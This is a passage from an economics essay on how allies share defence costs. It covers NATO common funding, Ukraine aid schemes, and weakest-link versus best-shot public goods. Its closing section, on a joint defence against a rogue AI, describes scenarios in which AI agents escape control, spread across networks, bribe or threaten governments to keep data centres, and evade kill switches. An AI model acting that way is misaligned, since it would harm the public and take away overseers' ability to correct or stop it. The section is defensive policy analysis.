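| Britain | 8.8 | 8.1 | 9.9 |
| West Germany | 7.9 | 3.7 | 13.8 |
| Denmark | 0.7 | 0.3 | 2.6 |
| Norway | 0.5 | 0.3 | 2.2 |
| Portugal | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Norway gave about seven times as large a share of its income to infrastructure as the United States did. Across 14 allies, the correlation between national income and the share of income given to infrastructure was −0.538. For the main forces in the same year, the correlation was +0.635. Both are significant at the 5% level.

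Cost sharing alone predicts only that larger allies need not pay disproportionately, not that the pattern will reverse. Olson and Zeckhauser used private benefits to explain why the smaller allies paid more. All the facilities were in continental Europe, where most of the smaller members were. The host country eventually owned them, and building them brought in foreign currency. Paying more was also a cheap way to gain prestige.

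Their table partly supports this rival explanation. The United States, Britain and Canada, the three members outside continental Europe, made three of the four lowest payments relative to income. Among the other 11 allies, the correlation shrinks to −0.28, which is not significant. Wealth seems to have mattered too. Of the eight smallest economies, the five richer ones all gave a larger percentage of their income than Greece, Turkey and Portugal. The evidence shows that small allies will pay heavily for a joint project under an agreed formula, but it can't show how much they would pay if the project were in someone else's country.

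### Common funding today

NATO's common funding still works this way. In 2024 the largest of its three budgets, about €2 billion, paid to run the command structure and the radar aircraft. Another €1.3 billion went to construction and communications systems, and €438 million to the headquarters. One project, partly paid for by the common budget, was a $285 million store for munitions and equipment at Powidz in Poland. NATO (2026) reported that in July 2026 the members also approved a €27 billion programme to modernise fuel depots and build new facilities, including pipelines, in the east and south-east of the alliance.

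According to SIPRI, the formula includes factors other than national income. These must matter a great deal for the United States, which has about half of the members' combined GDP but pays 14.9%, the same share as Germany. It paid about 22% before a 2019 deal that SIPRI describes as a way to pacify Trump.

At that price, common funding is a bargain for the United States, since the other members add about €5.70 for every euro it puts in. If all the members had the same tastes, the United States would want about six times as much common funding as the others would, and they would limit it. But these budgets are growing quickly, so the others haven't limited them recently, perhaps because the sums are too small for finance ministries to fight over.

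According to the War Department, Hegseth threatened to reduce American "dues" where other allies "do not spend with urgency". If he meant common funding, the threat would undermine this arrangement. A fixed percentage is useful because each member knows that the others will pay their share of the next unit, and his condition would make that uncertain.

It is also a poor threat. If Washington withheld its whole share in 2026 and the others made it up in proportion, Germany would have to pay about €140 million more, however much it was spending on its own army. An ally that raised its military budget to prevent this would pay for the whole increase itself, while every other member shared the benefit of the restored American money. Each ally would therefore have an incentive to free-ride on the others' increases.

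### Joint schemes without joint payment

Governments have recently set up several other schemes to pay for defence together, but most of them don't share marginal costs.

| Scheme | What the members share | Who pays for one more unit |
|---|---|---|
| NATO common funding | The whole cost, by fixed percentages | Every member |
| Prioritised Ukraine Requirements List (PURL) | A shopping list and a supplier | Whoever volunteers |
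| EU loans (SAFE) | Borrowing terms and, usually, a contract | The country that borrows |
| NATO operations | A plan and a command | Mainly the country that sends the troops |

PURL began in July 2025. Ukraine lists the American weapons it needs, agrees with Washington and NATO on packages of about $500 million each, and waits for other countries to pay for them. Germany, Norway and Poland shared the cost of one of the three packages that NATO (2025) announced that December. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *A year of PURL* (2026) records $6.7 billion in contributions from 29 countries. Norway gave $1.36 billion, one and a half times as much as Germany.

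No formula obliges other countries to match a donor's contribution, so an extra dollar of weapons normally costs the donor a dollar. The exception is a package that would fail without the last part of its funding. If a $500 million package for Ukraine needs a final $50 million to go ahead, the country that contributes the $50 million gets all $500 million of weapons delivered.

Contributions seem to be well short of NATO's aim of $15 billion for 2026 (Euromaidan Press, *Britain joins PURL*, 2026). The Ukrainian anti-corruption group NAKO (2026) puts contributions in 2025 at $4.3 billion, which leaves only about $2.4 billion for 2026 up to the date of the ministry's count.

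Rutte proposed that every ally give 0.25% of its GDP in military aid to Ukraine, which is closer to Schelling's plan. If the members later raised the percentage, they would all pay more. But NATO decides by consensus, and Britain, France, Spain, Italy and Canada blocked the proposal, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Five major NATO powers block NATO plan for additional military aid* (2026), which relays a report in The Telegraph. At least seven of the countries that backed the proposal were already giving more than 0.25%, so they would not have had to pay more.

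SAFE, short for Security Action for Europe, offers EU countries up to €150 billion in loans for weapons. The EU raises the money by issuing bonds backed by its budget, then lends it to the countries. In principle at least two countries must buy together, but EUbusiness notes that each borrower repays its own loan. Countries may also buy alone until 30 May 2026. According to Grosswald's *SAFE*, Poland has the largest allocation, €43.7 billion, and has directed most of it to its own arms industry.

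Cheap credit lowers the price of a tank a little. A country that could borrow for ten years at 5% on its own and at 4% through the EU would save about 8% of the loan in today's money, as if the other members had paid 8 cents of each euro borrowed. If members shared marginal costs in proportion to income, the others would pay most of each euro. Germany stayed out of SAFE, presumably because it can already borrow cheaply.

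### Why armies are different

Members that pay for a fixed percentage of one another's forces will want a say in what those forces do. A Spanish government that helped pay for an American aircraft carrier would object if the carrier left for the Pacific. In 1954 the French parliament refused to put French soldiers in a common European army. NATO doesn't pool most of the costs of an operation even when all its members approve it. Members can choose not to take part, and those that send troops pay for their own deployments.

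Private benefits make the problem worse. If NATO had shared the cost of all its members' forces by income in 1964, Portugal would have paid about 0.3% of the cost of its own battalions. Its allies would have paid for nearly all of its war in Angola, giving Portugal a strong incentive to raise more battalions.

Another difficulty is finding out what defence is worth to each member. Olson and Zeckhauser assumed that countries had revealed their preferences, but a country whose cost share depends on its stated benefit has a reason to understate it. Suppose each of the two allies reports the percentage of its income it wants to spend on defence, and the alliance sets the cost shares and the total accordingly. With these tastes, each pays exactly the percentage it reported. If both honestly report 10%, they get 15 units. If the small ally reports 5% instead, it pays 2.5 instead of 5, the total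 falls only to 12.5, and the small ally is better off. It does best by reporting that defence is worth nothing to it, but then the large ally buys 10 units alone and the agreement achieves nothing.

A formula based on national income largely avoids this, since governments can't easily hide the size of their economies. But it ignores differences in how threatened the allies feel. If the small ally feels more threatened and gives defence a weight of 0.2, it wants 30 units when it pays a third of the cost, while the large one still wants only 15. If both must agree, they buy 15, even though another unit would cost 1 and be worth about 1.4 to them combined. An income formula would cause the same dispute between Lithuania and Spain.

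Even with perfect shares, someone has to make the members pay, as the unpaid United Nations quotas of the early 1960s showed.

### Can better rules solve this?

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that designs rules to lead self-interested parties to a chosen result. In the early 1970s Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves found rules under which each party does best by honestly reporting how much it values a project. Suppose three allies would split the cost of a 9-unit pipeline equally, and it is worth 7, 1 and 2 units to them. After paying 3 each, the first gains 4, while the others lose 2 and 1. The group gains 1 overall, so they should build it.

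Under Clarke's rule, an ally whose report changes the decision pays a charge equal to the others' loss from that change. The first ally pays 3, because the pipeline leaves the others worse off by 3, and still gains 1. If the second ally exaggerated its loss to block the pipeline, it would pay 3 to avoid a loss of 2, so it has no reason to lie.

The rule has drawbacks for an alliance of independent states. The charges generally have to leave the alliance, because refunding them can bring back the incentive to lie. The two allies that lose from the pipeline also have to stay in the scheme and pay their shares.

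Gupta (2012), in *Designing institutions for global security*, instead has a neutral agency propose a complete deal, which members vote on. In the example, five countries face a hostile state. A joint effort of e is worth λe − e² to each country, where λ measures that country's public support for the effort, and each unit of effort costs 2 to the country that makes it. The squared term means that too much effort, such as an invasion, can harm the allies too. Three countries have a λ of 1, and the other two have 8 and 10.

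If each country acts on its own, the most eager one makes 4 units of effort and the rest make none. The best total for the group is only 1.9, so the problem here is too much effort. The most eager country would need 4.41 in compensation to cut back to 1.9. The second most eager would then want to add 1.1 units, and would need 1.21 in compensation not to. The three reluctant countries would each gain 10.29 from the lower total, so together they could easily pay the combined compensation of 5.62.

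The agency puts this proposal to a vote of the three payers and the most eager country, and all four must agree. No payer can leave the others to cover its share, because a single "no" vote cancels the deal. The same rule would work for the two allies. If the agency proposed that they buy 15 units and pay 13.2 and 1.8, both would vote for it.

The voting rule deals with free-riding on other countries' payments, but the agency has to know what effort is worth to each country. Gupta assumes that everyone knows this, so the scheme doesn't solve the problem of countries understating their benefits. It also treats a "yes" vote as binding, and it keeps the second most eager country out of the first vote because that country does better without the deal. NATO would struggle to exclude a member from a vote because it decides by consensus. Gupta suggests that career civil servants could run the agency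 with protections like those of central bankers, which might keep it neutral but wouldn't make a government pay.

### Union instead of alliance

Olson and Zeckhauser's other remedy was to replace the alliance with a political union, which can require its members to contribute. If the two allies merged, they would have a single income of 150 and buy 15 units, the optimum. The American states made a similar change. In the 1780s Congress could ask them for money but could not tax, and they often didn't pay. The constitution that took effect in 1789 gave the federal government its own power to tax.

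Olson and Zeckhauser thought that even a union of NATO's smaller members could help and would be in America's interest. Suppose a country with an income of 100 has two allies with incomes of 50 each. In the model without private benefits, the large country buys all 10 units of defence. If the two small allies unite, their combined income equals the large country's, and each side buys about 5.3 units. The large country's bill falls by almost half, but total defence rises only to 10.5, below the best amount of 20.

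The European allies and Canada together have about 94% of America's GDP, just above the 90% at which the second country in the model starts to contribute. But a European union with one army would need a government that could send French or Polish soldiers to war, and member countries would give up much more control that way than by paying for a pipeline.

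## When contributions do not simply add up: best shot and weakest link

Olson and Zeckhauser's model adds up the allies' contributions. This works for total firepower, since a shell does the same damage whichever country paid for it, but not for many other kinds of protection.

Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, compared three rules for turning separate contributions into a common result, which economists now call aggregation rules. The first simply adds the contributions up. Under the best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts. If an asteroid is heading for Earth, one rocket that deflects it saves everybody, and a weaker second rocket adds nothing. Under the weakest-link rule, only the smallest counts. Hirshleifer's classic example, recounted in *Public good agreements under the weakest‐link technology*, is an island whose people build dykes against flooding.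 The sea comes in at the lowest dyke, so its height determines how safe they all are.

Hirshleifer concluded that, compared with the sum, under-provision tends to be much milder under the weakest-link rule and worse under best shot.

### The two allies under each rule

In the earlier example of two allies with incomes of 100 and 50, now without private benefits, the large ally buys 10 units and the small one buys none if their contributions are summed.

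Now suppose that each ally guards half of a dyke, and that a unit of height costs each of them 1. The small ally would build its half no higher than 5, even if the large one promised to match it. The large ally would build to 10 if the other half were as high, but it gains nothing by building higher than the small ally, so it also stops at 5. The small ally therefore spends 10% of its income and the large one 5%, the reverse of the pattern Olson and Zeckhauser predicted.

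Neither ally is free-riding. If the large ally builds its half of the flood wall higher, the small one still can't safely build its own half lower, because the water would come over that half.

They still have too little protection. The best height is 7.5, where the two marginal benefits add up to 2, the cost of raising both halves by one unit. Hirshleifer's (1985) correction to *From weakest-link to best-shot* showed that if each party pays for its own part, the equilibrium is the highest level the less willing party would choose. Going higher would then benefit one party only at the other's expense.

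The large ally can do slightly better by paying for some of the small one's dyke. If the small ally keeps paying 5, the large one does best by raising both dykes to a height of about 5.25, which costs it 5.5. It gains the equivalent of about 0.01 units of private consumption, while the small ally gains about 0.24. To reach a height of 7.5, the small ally has to pay more as well. If it pays 6 and the large one pays 9, both are better off than at a height of 5.

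Under best shot there are two equilibria. In one, the large ally provides 10 units and the small one nothing. In the other, the small ally provides 5 and the large one rides free. If contributions were summed, the second outcome would require the large ally to commit to spending nothing, because it would otherwise add 5.5 units. Under best shot, it can't add to what the small ally has built. To get more than 5 units, it would have to pay for the whole amount itself, and it prefers to keep its money.

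So the outcome depends largely on which ally first convinces the other that it won't pay. Both may wait, which leaves them with no defence, or both may build, in which case the smaller effort achieves nothing.

The small ally risks paying for everything only if its income is at least about 39% of the large one's. Below that level, the large ally would rather buy 10 units itself than rely on what the small one would provide. West Germany's income was far below that level in 1964, so by this calculation the United States could not have left a best-shot good to it.

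| Rule | Large ally pays | Small ally pays | Common defence | Best level | Share of best level reached | Share reached if both incomes are 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 10 | 0 | 10 | 15 | 67% | 53% |
| Weakest link | 5 | 5 | 5 | 7.5 | 67% | 100% |
| Best shot, large ally provides | 10 | 0 | 10 | 15 | 67% | 50% |
| Best shot, small ally provides | 0 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 33% | 50% |

As the last column shows, Hirshleifer's ranking of the rules holds when the two allies have equal incomes. When one has twice the income of the other, the weakest-link rule does no better than the sum. When the incomes are 120 and 30, the weakest-link rule reaches 40% of the best level, while the sum reaches 80%. Incomes among NATO's members are far more unequal than that.

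These results also assume that the two halves of the dyke cost the same. If the small ally's section cost half as much as the large ally's, in line with its income, both allies would want a height of 10, which would also be the best height. Each would pay 10% of its income, so under-provision and unequal shares would both disappear. Both problems arise when a small country has a long section to defend. Lithuania has a small economy and borders both Belarus and Kaliningrad, while Luxembourg has no section of the front.

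### All or nothing

Some projects are worthless until they reach a certain size. Suppose an air-defence system costs 12 and does nothing until it is complete. It is worth 10 to the large ally and 5 to the small one, so neither would build it alone. But if the large ally offers 8, the small one does best to pay the remaining 4, because if it paid any less, the system would not be built. Any split of the full cost in which the small ally pays between 2 and 5 is an equilibrium. Both allies paying nothing is also an equilibrium, if each expects the other to pay nothing.

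If the system cost only 8, the large ally would be willing to build it alone, so the small ally could wait for it to do so. A small ally may therefore contribute to a more expensive project when it would not contribute to a cheaper one.

In his chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), the economist Scott Barrett expects somebody to provide an all-or-nothing good when one country's own benefit exceeds the whole cost. That country may provide it alone. His example is the polio vaccine, whose benefit to the United States exceeded its whole cost. When only the combined benefits exceed the cost, he thinks countries will still probably provide the good, but they have to coordinate, as European governments did to build the CERN physics laboratory.

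A threshold discourages free-riding only if people know roughly where it is. Suppose ten countries must together supply 100 units to prevent a disaster that would cost each of them 30, and a unit costs 1. If the other nine have supplied 90, the tenth will pay 10 to avoid losing 30. Now suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 50 and 150. Within that range, each unit lowers the risk of disaster by one percentage point. That is worth 3 to the ten countries together but only 0.3 to the country that pays 1 for it, so none of them will pay. Yet if each paid 15, they would certainly avoid the disaster and all be better off.

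If research narrows the range to between 90 and 110, each unit lowers the risk by five percentage points. That is worth 1.5 to the country that contributes it, so contributing makes sense again, provided the others contribute too. In this example, each country does better by free-riding once the range is wider than 30 units.

Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg found much the same in laboratory experiments. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012) reported that groups who knew the threshold almost always cooperated enough to avoid a catastrophic loss, even when they were unsure how large the loss would be. When groups were unsure where the threshold was, cooperation collapsed. In a second set of experiments, published in 2014, they varied the width of the range in which the threshold could lie. Groups often avoided the catastrophe when the range was narrow and almost never did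 when it was wide.

Knowing the threshold doesn't guarantee success, though. *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski et al., 2008) reports an experiment in which groups of six people, with €40 each, had to put €120 into a common account over ten rounds. If they fell short, they had a 90% chance of losing whatever they had kept. Only half of the groups reached the target, even though paying €20 each would have left everyone with €20, while paying nothing would have left them with an average of €4.

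Players in such experiments all have the same amount of money and stand to lose a few euros. Governments facing a real catastrophe have more at stake, but they also have to agree on how richer and poorer countries should share the cost.

### Smallpox, asteroids and the climate

In *Why cooperate?*, Barrett sorts global public goods into single best efforts, weakest links and aggregate efforts, which correspond to Hirshleifer's three rules. He gives an example of each in *Why we need to focus on global public goods*, a short article for the magazine *Resources*.

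His example of a single best effort is deflecting an asteroid that would otherwise wipe out humanity. He is confident that money would not be the obstacle, because it would be in one country's interest to pay for everything. This is persuasive when the alternative is extinction, since no capable country would want to gamble on another one acting. It is less persuasive for a smaller asteroid that threatens one region, because several distant countries might be able to launch a rocket and each could have a reason to wait for another to act.

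Smallpox eradication depended on the weakest link, because every country had to keep vaccinating as long as the virus was spreading anywhere. When the campaign began, the disease was killing over a million people a year, almost all in poor countries. Rich countries also stood to gain, because eradication would let them stop using a vaccine that was costly and sometimes dangerous. The last naturally occurring case was in Somalia in 1977.

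Richer countries had good reason to pay for the campaign in poorer ones. Eradication is all or nothing, so helping the last few countries is worth far more than raising the other half of the dyke, where the large ally would pay for only a quarter of a unit of extra height. Richer countries did contribute, and the Soviet Union alone donated more than a billion doses of vaccine.

Money can strengthen a link that is weak because a country is poor, but it may not help if the government is unwilling or has lost control. The International Task Force on Global Public Goods' volume suggests that eradicating smallpox may have been possible only because of a pause in Sudan's civil war. Barrett doubts that the world could do it today, given the later collapse of the Somali state. He also notes that China, which could have afforded to report the SARS outbreak, concealed it and left other countries unable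 to protect themselves in time.

An ordinary treaty may also be the wrong way to provide a weakest-link good such as disease eradication. Governments can choose not to join a treaty, and eradication fails if even one country with the disease stays out.

Barrett's example of aggregate effort is limiting climate change, which he considers the hardest of the three. When he wrote, shortly after the Bali climate conference of 2007, neither the United States nor China was responsible for more than a quarter of the problem. No country could solve it alone, and each could save money by leaving the work to others.

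### When allies can see one another's choices

Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested the three rules on people playing for money. When the players moved in turn, their behaviour strongly confirmed the theory, and they free-rode least under the weakest-link rule and most under best shot. They made only partial progress towards the predicted behaviour when they chose at the same time.

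Moving in turn helps because the weakest-link game has many equilibria. The two allies can each build to a height of 5, but if each expects the other to stop at 3, they will both stop at 3. An ally that builds to 5 first, where the other can see it, removes the doubt. Under best shot, the first mover can instead visibly provide nothing.

Larger groups find it much harder to coordinate on high effort. In *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990), John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil had people choose an effort level in a game where the lowest choice in the group limited everyone's reward. Groups of 14 to 16 people fell to the lowest possible level within a few rounds, while most pairs who kept the same partner reached the highest. In a group of 16, one cautious person can waste the efforts of the other 15. Secrecy adds to the difficulty,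 as Barbieri and Malueg show in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, because when the parties don't know one another's costs, even the best equilibrium is inefficient.

NATO is a large group too, but its joint planning, inspections and annual meetings let each government see what the others are building. If much of the common defence depends on its weakest part, those arrangements may be worth more than one would expect from their small budgets.

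Hirshleifer thought the weakest-link rule also explained why people behave unselfishly in disasters, when everyone's survival may depend on each person doing their duty. The same rule could help explain Britain's steady effort in the Second World War.

### Which rule do real alliances follow?

Conybeare, Murdoch and Sandler (1994), in *Alternative Collective-Goods Models of Military Alliances*, extended the joint-product model to cover best shot and weakest link, and devised a test to distinguish between them. An ally should watch the strongest member's forces under best shot and the weakest member's under weakest link. They applied the test to the two opposing European alliances before the First World War, using figures for 1880–1914, and to NATO and the Warsaw Pact from the early 1960s to 1987.

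French policy before 1914 looks like that of a country worried about a weak link. France feared that Germany would defeat it before the Russian army could mobilise. In 1913 it agreed to lend Russia large sums for railways, on condition that Russia built lines that would bring its troops to the frontier faster. In the same year France lengthened its own military service from two years to three. If contributions simply added up, we would expect France to cut back as Russia grew stronger. But Germany was enlarging its army too, so France had reason to do more however the allies' contributions combined.

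Studies of NATO spending face the same difficulty. Under a pure weakest-link rule, allies would respond to one another's increases by raising their own spending or not at all. Kuokštytė and Kuokštis estimate a slightly negative response, which rules out a pure weakest link across whole budgets. Such a response could come from a mixture of rules, or from private benefits when contributions simply add up.

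A mixture of these rules is likely because a defence budget buys different things. Nuclear deterrence is close to best shot, since the American arsenal largely determines how much an attacker has to fear. Artillery shells add up when any ally can send them to the front. Air defence and border defence are closer to the weakest-link rule, because an attacker can choose where to strike. Nunn's 1984 argument about ammunition stocks was also a weakest-link argument.

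Few of these match a pure rule exactly. The UN Department of Economic and Social Affairs (UN DESA, 2023) also lists a rule for weaker-link goods, for which the smallest contribution matters most but the others still count. A strong Polish army would help Lithuania somewhat even if Lithuania's own defences were poor. *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) is fairly optimistic about such goods, because countries can design arrangements that leave them better off and need no enforcement.

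Larger NATO members already pay to strengthen weak links. The Baltic states have no fighter jets of their own, so other allies have taken turns patrolling their airspace since 2004, and Germany is building up a brigade of about 5,000 troops in Lithuania. That brigade may protect Germany better in Lithuania than it would at home.

The rule also determines how much harm a low spender does. Luxembourg provides less than 0.1% of NATO's military spending, so if it spent nothing, the alliance would lose very little firepower and no part of the front. But if Estonia left its border undefended, another American aircraft carrier in the Pacific would not close the gap.

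## Who would contribute to a joint defence against a rogue AI

Olson and Zeckhauser's model does not require the enemy to be a country. States could also form an alliance against a rogue AI, meaning an AI system that pursues its own goals against human control and that its developer can no longer stop. Each government would still have to decide how much to contribute and how much to leave to others. But the defence would consist of several tasks, and countries' contributions would combine differently in each, so the countries that contribute to one task may not be the ones that contribute to another.

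### The scenario

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises in which the American research organisation RAND simulated a rogue AI attack. Officials, former officials and policy analysts played the US president's security advisers. At the start of the game, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the game, the players learn that the attackers are AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) that nobody controls. The agents have spread through computer systems around the world and begun taking over factories, for no known reason.

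Suppose something similar happens and threatens many states, and they can defeat the system together but none can do so cheaply alone. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates cases where regaining control is "extremely costly" from cases where it is "impossible". Once an attack has begun, free-riding is a problem only in the costly cases, because no state can benefit from others' efforts if they all fail. But he argues that good preparation can turn some impossible cases into costly ones, so what states do beforehand matters for both.

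A state can contribute money, computers or skilled people. It can also disconnect some of its own networks and accept the damage, a contribution that would not appear in any defence budget.

### AI safety as a public good

Most writing about AI and public goods is about preventing a rogue AI, not fighting one. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) argues that measures to keep AI under control protect everyone, including companies and countries that paid nothing, so each company and country has a reason to let others pay. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) makes the same point in a footnote and proposes an international AI safety research project to which countries would contribute jointly.

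Blomquist and colleagues distinguish between safety itself, which benefits everyone, and the tools that produce it. When one country uses powerful computers, research money or skilled staff, less is left for others, and governments may keep safety tools secret to protect a technological lead. Some safety research also makes AI more capable, which is another reason not to share it. Safety research therefore has private benefits, which should lead governments to spend more on it, but secrecy reduces the benefit that spills over to everyone else.

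The paper also uses Olson's term "privileged group" for a group in which at least one member gains enough from a public good to provide it whatever the others do. A great power might make AI safer purely out of self-interest, much as the United States provided deterrence. But Blomquist and colleagues warn that great powers acting separately may also race one another.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) rightly distinguishes racing from free-riding. A free-rider neglects safety to save money, whereas a racer neglects it to avoid falling behind. Suppose two companies each divide their effort between speed and safety. A company's chance of finishing first is its share of the combined effort on speed, and the chance of a disaster is the percentage of its own effort that the winner put into speed. Winning safely would benefit the winner as much as a disaster would harm each company. In equilibrium,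 both put 20% of their effort into speed, so the risk of disaster is 20%. If both halved that percentage, each would still have an even chance of winning, and the risk would fall to 10%. With five companies, the equilibrium risk is 29%.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, finds the same tendency in a fuller model. When more firms divide a fixed pool of resources, the industry puts more into speed and the risk of catastrophe rises. Other models apply this trade-off to states. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) examines two states racing to deploy a technology that endangers both. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) examines how the race depends on what states know about one another's capabilities, and *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen,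 Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) examines the price of computing power. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, which presents related work by Trager and others, cautions that safety research alone may not make AI safe. One possible reason is that a developer who needs fewer resources to make a system safe may use the rest to go faster.

Countries could still be racing to develop AI after one has escaped. A country that shuts down its data centres to stop a rogue AI using them would then fall behind rivals that keep theirs running. In Olson and Zeckhauser's model, an ally that spends more on defence loses only the money, so a contributor may lose more here than in NATO.

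### Five tasks with different payers

de Neufville (2021), in *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, summarises a review he wrote with Seth Baum. They ask whether a good is excludable, whether it is rival, and whether success depends on a single actor or on many. Their subject is AI in general, but the same questions help to sort the parts of a joint defence.

| Task | How contributions combine | Private benefit | Likely payer |
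|---|---|---|---|
| Technical countermeasures | Mostly best shot | Large | The United States, China and their AI companies |
| Denying the AI computers, money and network access | Close to weakest link | Small | Each state at home, with rich states helping poor ones |
| Detection and warning | Best shot once someone notices; until then it depends on the least candid developer | Medium | States with AI companies or large intelligence agencies |
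| Protecting one's own infrastructure | Each state mainly protects itself | Large | Every state that can afford it |
| Holding out under threat | Weakest link | Small or negative | Whoever is threatened |

**Technical countermeasures.** Few countries could find a way to disable the system, but if one laboratory does, everyone can benefit, and a weaker method adds little. Chatham House, a British think tank, reports that the United States and China together invest more in AI than the rest of the world. It puts private American investment at $110 billion and expected Chinese investment for 2025 at $98 billion. The figures may not be fully comparable, but they suggest the countries are close in size. In the best-shot version of the two-ally example, the smaller ally risks paying for everything if its income is at least 39% of the larger one's. The United States and China could therefore each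 wait for the other to act.

Two countries able to build a countermeasure to a rogue AI probably wouldn't wait for each other to do it, because neither would trust the other's countermeasure on its own computers. France built nuclear weapons for much the same reason. Duplicating the work wouldn't be wasteful if nobody knew which method would work. If two independent attempts each have a 50% chance of success, there is a 75% chance that at least one succeeds.

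With a few drastic measures, the risk is that one state does too much rather than too little. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines extreme interventions that one state could in principle carry out alone and at short notice. Gruetzemacher notes that when a system has established itself in several countries, states must either coordinate or violate one another's sovereignty. The most frightened government might then do too much, like the most eager country in Gupta's example, because it ignores the damage to its neighbours.

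Countries could defend against a rogue AI by denying it the computers it needs to run on, and the money and network access it may need to spread. If every country but one does this, the system may survive in that one. But a country with few computers could shelter the system without giving it much room to grow, so the defence doesn't depend entirely on the weakest link. The restrictions also have to last. Gruetzemacher warns that if countries lift them before they have removed the threat, they are back where they started. The weakest link may therefore be the first country that can no longer tolerate staying disconnected.

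Rich countries have good reason to help, as they did with smallpox, but each would rather that another rich country paid. Suppose closing a rogue AI's last refuge costs 6 units, and doing so is worth 2 to the poor country that has to do it and 10 to each of three rich ones. Any of the three would pay the missing 4 if it knew the other two wouldn't, so they may all wait. A joint fund in which each country pays a fixed percentage, like NATO's common funding, would remove the reason to wait.

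The AI could make contributing more expensive. If it offers the poor country something worth 5 to leave the refuge open, closing it effectively costs 11, and the missing amount rises from 4 to 9. One rich country would still pay that. If the offer is worth 7, the missing amount is 11, which is more than any rich country would pay alone, so the rich countries have to agree on how to split it.

Countries might find it easier to stay disconnected if each government promised to keep its restrictions for as long as everyone else did. *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (2025) shows that the best reply in a weakest-link game is to match the lowest contribution, and suggests that players who commit to this rule can overcome a lack of trust. But governments would need some way to check that others were keeping the promise, and a country that ran out of food or medicine would probably break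 it anyway.

**Detection and warning.** *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) treats loss of control as a problem of "indications and warning", intelligence agencies' term for signs of a coming attack. One good warning can serve every country, but whoever has it can keep it secret or tell only friends. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) argues that even competing countries and companies gain from sharing certain safety information. That is probably true of general research, but it seems less likely to be true of the most urgent warning, which may have to come from the developer whose system has escaped. Admitting the escape could ruin the company or embarrass its government, much as SARS embarrassed China.

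**Protecting one's own infrastructure.** A country that can run its hospitals, banks and power stations without the affected networks gets most of the benefit itself. RAND has recently published two arguments that this kind of resilience is in the American national interest. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, wants it to be a core part of a competitive AI strategy. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to concentrate on avoiding strategic disaster whatever course AI takes.

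Neither argument depends on what other countries do, so free-riding should be less of a problem for this task than for the others. Backup systems would not remove the AI, but they also have a public benefit, because a government that knows its people can get through a month without the internet is more likely to order a shutdown that protects everyone.

**Holding out under threat.** Suppose the AI threatens to disable one country's power grid unless the government lets it keep a data centre. Refusing would cost that country 30 units but would be worth 10 units to each of 20 countries, including the threatened one. The threatened country would give in because refusing would leave it 20 units worse off, even though the group would gain a net 170. The other 19 could persuade it to refuse by each paying it a little over 1 unit, provided it believed they would pay.

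The comparison with the Baltic states is weak here. Lithuania can expect nothing good from surrendering to Russia, so it has a strong private reason to resist. But a government threatened by an AI might think it could protect itself by giving in.

### Where the comparison with NATO breaks down

Olson and Zeckhauser's explanation of NATO also depends on conditions that a coalition against a rogue AI might not meet. NATO's members agreed on who the enemy was, governments supplied the defence, members could not easily exclude one another from its benefits, and they had years to adjust their budgets.

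In RAND's exercises, the players didn't know for the first week whom they were fighting, and their best responses to different attackers were incompatible. They wanted to prepare for war around Taiwan if China was responsible, but they needed China's help to lock down networks quickly if it was a rogue AI. They also wanted ways to deter other states from taking advantage of the crisis, so part of their effort would have gone into guarding against possible partners.

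Even a slight disagreement about the danger can stop a country from contributing. In the two-ally model without private benefits, if the allies have incomes of 100 and 95 and both give defence a weight of 0.1, the smaller one buys 2.6 units. If the smaller ally's government is a little less worried and gives defence a weight of 0.095 instead, it buys nothing. Private benefits would reduce this effect, as they do in NATO, but they are small for some of the tasks.

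Much of the defence would also come from companies. Players in RAND's exercises pointed out that most people who understand advanced AI work in the private sector. Shutting down dangerous machines would require help from the companies that make and use them, some of which would be foreign. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), AI companies are already building emergency brakes, but researchers don't know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

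A company has weaker reasons than a state to pay for protection. If a company worth $1 trillion causes $20 trillion of damage, its shareholders can lose at most 5% of that through their shares. A global disaster would hurt them in other ways too, but it would also hurt everyone else. And a company can't tax the people it protects. Governments can require companies to take precautions or pay them to do so. The most important AI companies are in the United States and China, so those two governments can do more of this than any others.

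Excluding countries that don't pay would be easier in some respects than it is in NATO. De Neufville notes that individual and group interests are usually easier to reconcile when a good is excludable but non-rival, because only those who pay can use it. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* suggests that members of its proposed safety project could own commercially valuable inventions together or license them cheaply, which would give countries a reason to join. But withholding a warning or a countermeasure from a country that hasn't paid might let the AI survive there. In that case, threatening to exclude the country would be no more credible than threatening to let an ally fall to the Soviet Union.

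### Before an attack and during one

NATO members took eleven years to come close to meeting their pledge to spend 2% of GDP on defence. In RAND's scenario, a week passes before anyone knows who the enemy is. Even Germany, which announced its special defence fund within days of the invasion of Ukraine, could not turn the money into equipment in weeks.

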